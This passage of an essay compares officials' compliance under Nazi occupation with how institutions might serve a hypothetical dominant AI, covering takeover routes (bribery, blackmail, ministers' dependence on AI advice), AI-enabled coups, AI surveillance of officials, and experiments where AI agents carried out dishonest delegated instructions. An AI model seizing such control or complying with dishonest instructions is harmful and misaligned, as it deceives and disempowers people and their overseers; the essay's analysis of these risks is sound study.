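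A study of Milgram's recordings also raises doubts about belief in science as the motive. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, reports that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy analysed 136 sessions. Each shock was part of a five-step memory test sequence, from reading the question to giving the correct answer aloud. Participants who went to the end broke the rules in an average of 48.4% of their sequences, often by reading the next question while the learner was screaming. Those who eventually quit had broken them in 30.6% of their sequences before that point. The most obedient participants therefore kept giving shocks while often neglecting the procedure of the research that was supposed to justify them. It is unclear from the tapes whether they did so from stress, carelessness or something else.

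Engaged followership describes believers such as László Ferenczy in Hungary very well. In its simplest form it cannot explain routine compliance, because the officials who complied routinely did not share the occupier's aim. But an official who identified with his own ministry or police force instead could work hard for an aim he disliked, because his institution had accepted it. This version fits Lentz and the Paris prefecture, though the laboratory studies did not test it.

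### Small steps

Milgram's participants gave 29 weaker shocks before reaching 450 volts. Grzyb and Dolinski describe how other psychologists have used this gradual increase to explain obedience. On this account, the first shock does little more than signal a mistake, and each later one is only slightly stronger than the last, so people who have started tend to continue. Stopping is also awkward, because someone who refuses to give the tenth shock has to explain to himself why he gave the ninth.

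The Antwerp police are the best example under occupation. They first delivered expulsion orders, then escorted labour conscripts, then closed off streets while Germans made arrests, and 13 days later made the arrests themselves. Each task was similar enough to the previous one to look like more of the same work.

In the Netherlands and France, however, different officials usually carried out different steps. The clerk who compiled a register in 1941 was rarely the policeman who used it in 1942. The early measures therefore probably mattered more for the lists they produced than for their effect on officials' consciences. The lists made later arrests quicker and easier to treat as routine.

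Officials who had complied could also change course. The Brussels authorities kept a register of Jews in 1940 but refused to distribute the star or arrest Jews in 1942. In Vabre, in southern France, the police chief Hubert Landes began to warn Jews after his men had taken part in a mass arrest. Small steps made compliance easier, but a clear rule or a bad experience could stop officials from going further.

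### Fear, anticommunism and attitudes to Jews

Fear helps to explain the Antwerp arrests of 28 August 1942, but not the raid there two weeks later or the paperwork of 1940.

Some police forces also shared an enemy with the Germans, which made cooperation easier. Oberg's agreement with Bousquet treated communists as a common opponent, and French policemen who already worked with the Germans against the Resistance may have found further requests less strange. This cooperation had limits. The Danish police arrested about 300 communists, partly using their own lists, but took no part in the raid on the Jews.

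Hostility to Jews influenced some officials, but others complied without showing any. According to Rosenberg, Fernand Carles, the prefect of the Nord department, had a Jewish wife and still faithfully carried out orders from both Vichy and the Germans.

Some officials took advantage of the persecution. Rosenberg describes how the Seine prefecture chose to clear a district of Paris with a reputation as a Jewish ghetto, giving tuberculosis as the official reason. The district had the second-lowest death rate of the city's 17 tuberculosis districts. The historian Isabelle Backouche argues that its residents were easy to expel because they could hardly object, and the city could hope to avoid rehousing or compensating many of them. She does not think the planners wanted to kill them, and nearly 60% of the Jews they expelled escaped deportation.

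Indifference was probably more common among officials than hatred. In 1993 Baruch found the minutes of a French administrative meeting held on 16 December 1940 about the statute excluding Jews from public posts. Mediapart (2024) describes their tone as appallingly insensitive and indifferent. The minutes are valuable evidence because the officials had no reason yet to defend themselves. Nico Wouters found that the Belgian railway's managers apparently never discussed the deportation trains separately, which also suggests indifference, though their silence is weaker evidence than the French minutes.

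### What officials said after the war

Most other evidence of motive comes from officials who were defending their careers or their freedom. They had good reason to emphasise orders and fear, and to leave out ambition and dislike of Jews. Postwar investigators asked mainly about loyalty to the nation, so many officials never had to explain their part in the persecution. Pollack describes how former prefects defended their conduct against a "black legend" that portrayed them all as faithful servants of Vichy, but both the prefects and their critics had reasons to simplify.

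The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale with Milgram's participants, who gave many different explanations in interviews after the experiment. *A truth that does not always speak its name* (2018), a reply from supporters of engaged followership, points out that such explanations can be attempts to answer an accusation of bad behaviour.

An official who said he had only followed orders may have been describing how obeying felt. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* reviews work by Emilie Caspar, who found that brain activity differed between people who gave shocks under orders and people who chose freely. But this difference cannot show that someone was unable to refuse.

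### Why officials refused some orders and not others

Officials' refusals are better evidence of why they complied than their later statements. In November 1942 Antwerp's prosecutor protected Belgians from arrest for forced labour, after doing nothing about the arrests of Jewish families that summer. Dutch mayors had refused in December 1941 to have their police detain workers who had left their jobs in Germany. Belgian judges went on strike in January 1943, as Baruch mentions, over a dispute unrelated to the Jews. Obedience alone cannot explain why officials who disobeyed in such cases obeyed when the victims were Jews.

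The changing course of the war explains part of the Belgian case, but the Dutch mayors acted when Germany still controlled most of Europe. Citizenship also seems to have mattered in Antwerp, where, according to Van Goethem, 8% of Jews had Belgian nationality in the spring of 1942. Yet most Jews in the Netherlands were Dutch citizens, and Dutch officials still did much less for them than for Dutch workers. The most likely explanation is that many officials did not think they had a duty to protect Jews, whatever their citizenship.

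Protecting workers could also help a Dutch mayor's career, while abandoning Jews put it at little risk. The historian Peter Romijn, whose research Bakker summarises, found that mayors with a reputation for firmness towards the Germans had enough credit to continue in office after the war. Investigators opened files on 950 mayors, and the authorities dismissed 509. But the charges against the pro-German mayors of Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague did not mention the Jews deported from their cities.

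A study by Wouters, listed by CegeSoma, the Belgian research centre on the war, compares mayors in Belgium, the Netherlands and northern France between 1938 and 1946. The long period is useful because a mayor who expected to stay in office had to consider the people who would still live in his town after the Germans left. Most of them were not Jewish, and many had sons or husbands whom the Germans wanted for labour.

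## Whether institutions would serve a dominant AI in the same way

Germany needed few believers among the officials of occupied Europe, because most of them did the work anyway. A dominant AI, meaning a hypothetical AI system or group of systems with enough power to direct states and other institutions, might be able to rely on officials in the same way. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

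1. A dominant AI gains control over the people who give officials their orders.
2. Its instructions reach officials through the normal channels and in legal form.
3. Officials comply for the same reasons as under occupation: to protect their careers, because the order looks lawful, or because obeying is part of the job.
4. A dominant AI therefore needs few people who support it.

No such AI exists, so the argument as a whole is speculation. The historical record is good evidence of how officials treat orders from above, and experiments offer some evidence of how people respond to instructions from a machine, but how an AI would come to control a government is guesswork.

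### Control over the people who give orders

An outside power may need to control only a few posts. In Hungary in 1944, László Baky and László Endre could direct gendarmes, mayors and village clerks from two posts in the Interior Ministry. But Germany had an army in the country when Horthy let the two men take those posts. An AI would have to gain control by other means, such as bribery, blackmail or ministers' growing dependence on its advice.

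*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such dependence could develop step by step, with people losing their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI deliberately seizing power. Politicians might still formally make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. This is a prediction based on the incentives states have to adopt AI. If it is right, a minister could give an official an order that originated with an AI while sincerely believing it was his own.

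A dominant AI would need to control more than one minister, because officials who obey orders can also obey an order to stop, as the gendarmes in Budapest and the police in Antwerp did. It would have to control or sideline everyone else whose instructions officials might accept, including prosecutors and judges.

### Normal channels and lawful authority

Giving orders a legal form helped the Germans but was not essential. Sending them through the occupied country's own authorities probably mattered more, because people obeyed those authorities more readily than a foreign power.

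The Germans could also claim some authority under the Hague Regulations, whereas an AI has no comparable legal standing. If it gave orders openly, officials would have a simple reason to reject them.

If an AI acted through ministers, however, it would have their authority, which is stronger than an occupier's because officials owe their own government an obedience they never owed Seyss-Inquart. Vichy France is therefore a closer comparison than the Netherlands. Dutch officials knew that the Germans were behind the anti-Jewish measures, which gave them a patriotic reason to refuse, though few acted on it. An official who did not know that an AI was behind an order would not have that reason.

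### The shortage of staff

Germany's main weakness was a lack of people. A dominant AI could use many copies of itself as clerks and supervisors, but it would lack people to knock on doors and take families away, at least until robots could do this.

A dominant AI would depend on different officials than the Germans did. The Germans most needed town-hall clerks to compile the registers, but an AI with access to digital records could probably list the members of a minority without any clerk's help. It would still need police to make the arrests, and the regular Dutch police became reluctant to do this work within weeks. The officials it relied on might therefore be less dependable than those the Germans most needed.

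But a dominant AI could supervise officials much more closely. A Paris policeman could knock once and report that nobody was home. An AI that could check such a report against camera footage and phone locations would often catch an officer who did this. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make state surveillance more pervasive and more accurate. Warnings and careless searches usually saved more people than open refusal did, so losing these methods could matter more than any change in officials' willingness to obey.

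### Staying to prevent something worse

Karel Frederiks stayed at the Dutch Interior Ministry because he expected a Dutch Nazi to replace him if he left. Under a dominant AI, an official's replacement might be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. The official could tell himself that a person in his post can at least make exceptions. That could well be true, but it would also give him a reason to stay whatever he was asked to do. The contrast between Frederiks and Camille Ernst suggests judging such an official by what he does with the post.

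Officials under occupation could also expect the Germans to leave one day, so careerists had a reason to care how a future government would judge them. They would not have that reason if a dominant AI looked permanent.

Officials' compliance would depend heavily on whom the AI harmed. Dutch mayors and the Antwerp prosecutor refused German orders when the victims were workers they felt responsible for. An AI whose measures visibly threatened everyone, including officials' own families, would probably meet far more resistance than the Germans met when they persecuted Jews. The argument that officials would comply is more convincing for measures against an unpopular minority, or for harm spread over so many offices that no single official can see it.

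### Experiments on obeying an AI

In four online experiments, 1,701 volunteers received an unethical instruction from a supervisor, either a person or an AI. In the first three, they played a personnel officer who had to propose a pay cut of up to $5,000 for a single parent with a two-year-old child. The supervisor, who in the story also decided on their promotions, then told them that single parents miss more work and that the cut should be $4,151. The volunteers could change their proposal, and the researchers calculated how far they moved:

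Adherence = (final choice − first choice) ÷ (instruction − first choice)

A score of 0 means someone ignored the instruction, and 1 means they followed it completely. In the first experiment, the average was 0.31 for the human supervisor and 0.24 for the AI. Someone who had first proposed a cut of $1,000 would have raised it to about $1,980 when instructed by the human and $1,760 when instructed by the AI. In the fourth experiment, where the volunteers believed they were setting a real person's bonus, the scores were 0.40 and 0.29. People followed the AI about a quarter less than the human, but many still followed it to some extent.

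The volunteers' reluctance did not depend on how advanced the AI seemed. They were no more willing to follow an AI that supposedly had emotions than one without them. They were also no more willing to follow a human supervisor whom the researchers described as having little empathy or foresight than to follow the AI.

The gap between human and AI supervisors was especially large among people who said they generally obeyed their superiors without question. Their habit of obedience seems to have been tied to human bosses. Normal channels therefore matter more to the argument, because an AI that passed its instructions through a human manager might avoid most of this reluctance, though the experiments did not test this.

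Experiments with robots have given less consistent results. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) describes a shortened version of Milgram's experiment in which a robot gave the orders to 20 people and a professor gave them to another 20. Obedience was very high in both groups, at 90% according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when robot tells them*. However, the supposed shocks stopped at 150 volts, a third of Milgram's maximum, and groups of 20 are too small to rule out a moderate difference between robot and professor.

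Maj, Grzyb and colleagues later compared a humanoid robot with a human as the supervisor of a boring task (*Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, 2025). Such a task is closer to office work than giving electric shocks is.

A robot's apparent authority has had different effects in different experiments. The literature review in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) describes one experiment in which people worked with both a human and a robot and were influenced more by whichever had authority. In another, people complied more with a robot that did not act as an authority. In a third, people were less willing to comply with punishments from a robot and might not accept its right to punish. An AI that openly disciplined officials might therefore have more trouble getting them to comply than one that left discipline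 to their usual superiors.

The newest evidence concerns conformity, or adjusting one's answer to match other people's, rather than obedience to orders. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 165 people at a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank. Participants answered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some first heard answers from people on a video call who were working for the researchers. Others first heard recordings in a synthetic voice, which they thought was an AI. On 12 of the dilemmas, the group or the supposed AI gave an answer that went against common moral views.

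The researchers used an index on which lower values mean more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the human group, 1.56 with an AI that only gave its answer, and 1.23 with an AI that added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. A short justification brought the AI's influence close to that of a unanimous human group. The German story that deportees were being sent to work in the East may have had a similar effect. But the study's dilemmas were hypothetical, and the supposed AI had no power over anyone.

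These experiments suggest that many people will not refuse an instruction just because it comes from a machine. This gives some support to the premise that officials would comply, but the volunteers' careers were not at stake, and nobody asked them to make an arrest.

### A state that no longer needs officials

The main objection to the argument is that a dominant AI might not need human officials for long. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces. Those people can refuse orders, and a government that does too much harm to the groups they come from risks being overthrown. If AI systems did the work of police, soldiers and administrators, this limit on governments would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to one that lives on oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens' taxes and consent.

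Governments would have reasons to make this change even if no AI pushed for it. AI systems could work without rest and apply rules more consistently than people. As long as someone controlled them, they also wouldn't take bribes, build up independent power or object on grounds of conscience. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that laws could require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect competition between states to create strong pressure against such rules.

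*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a related argument about human leaders. A leader who wants to seize power has usually needed many soldiers and officials to go along with him, and their refusal could stop him. He would no longer have to persuade these people if AI systems loyal to him could do their work.

*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) imagines AI systems doing most law enforcement and fighting wars. In that world, it would hardly matter whether officials obeyed. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, argues that AI is reducing the number of people a group needs to cause serious political disruption through cyberattacks. The post is an opinion about disruption, and taking control of an administration and running it is much harder.

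All of these are forecasts. There is good historical evidence that rulers have depended on human cooperation, but none yet that a state can do without it. If the forecasts are right, officials' compliance would matter mostly during a transition, when AI systems could direct institutions but not yet replace the people in them. Officials who helped automate their departments during that time would also remove a later chance to refuse.

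### AI agents in officials' jobs

Some experimental evidence suggests what might be lost if AI agents replaced human subordinates. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people to report die rolls, with higher numbers earning more. Some participants wrote instructions for an agent to report for them, and the researchers gave the instructions to both human agents and AI models. They repeated the test with a task in which people could under-report their income to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross.

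Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to be completely dishonest, although refusing cost them money. The AI agents carried out about 60% of them in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer systems have since replaced all four, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

The human refusal rate in the die-roll experiment is also a poor predictor of how often real officials refuse. Most of the human agents refused to cheat for a stranger, but fewer than ten of more than 200,000 Dutch officials refused to sign the Aryan declaration. The officials had jobs to protect, while the agents risked a few cents. The agents could also see that they were being asked to lie, whereas the officials only had to state their ancestry truthfully.

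Köbis and colleagues also found that people were more willing to cheat when they could avoid asking for it directly. About 95% were honest when they reported their own die rolls, and about 75% when they had to give a machine exact rules. When they could simply set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit, only about 15% chose full honesty. A senior official could give an AI agent a target without asking how the agent would meet it, much as Horthy chose not to see his government's anti-Jewish decrees.

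### Law-following AI

Law-following AI is a proposal to design AI agents that refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. In government, such agents might restore part of the check that human refusal provides. Under Nazi occupation, they would have helped most where the persecution broke laws still in force, as the police raids in Antwerp did.

But the design could have the same weakness as legalism, because rulers can change the law, as the governments of Vichy France and Norway did. An agent that treated every new statute as binding would have prepared the arrest lists in both countries. A dominant AI that influenced legislation could also get around the safeguard by changing the law. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that AI systems might one day write and interpret laws that people can no longer understand.

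Designers could instead have the agent test each order against the constitution and international law. Belgium's jurists did this in 1940, but their doctrine of passive execution still let officials apply ordinances they had found unconstitutional. An agent would therefore also need a clear rule against helping with any measure it found unlawful, and a way to settle disputes about what the law means. If it deferred to the courts, anyone who controlled them could control the agent. If it relied on its own judgment, people would have to trust an AI to decide which of their government's laws were valid.

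A short list of forbidden acts that no new law could override would be harder to get around. The Dutch Instructions of 1937 contained such a rule against mass deportation, although few officials took it seriously. Experiments by Köbis and colleagues give this approach some support. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed directly after the user's instructions, did more to stop AI agents from cheating than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. Some models still sometimes cheated under the explicit ban.
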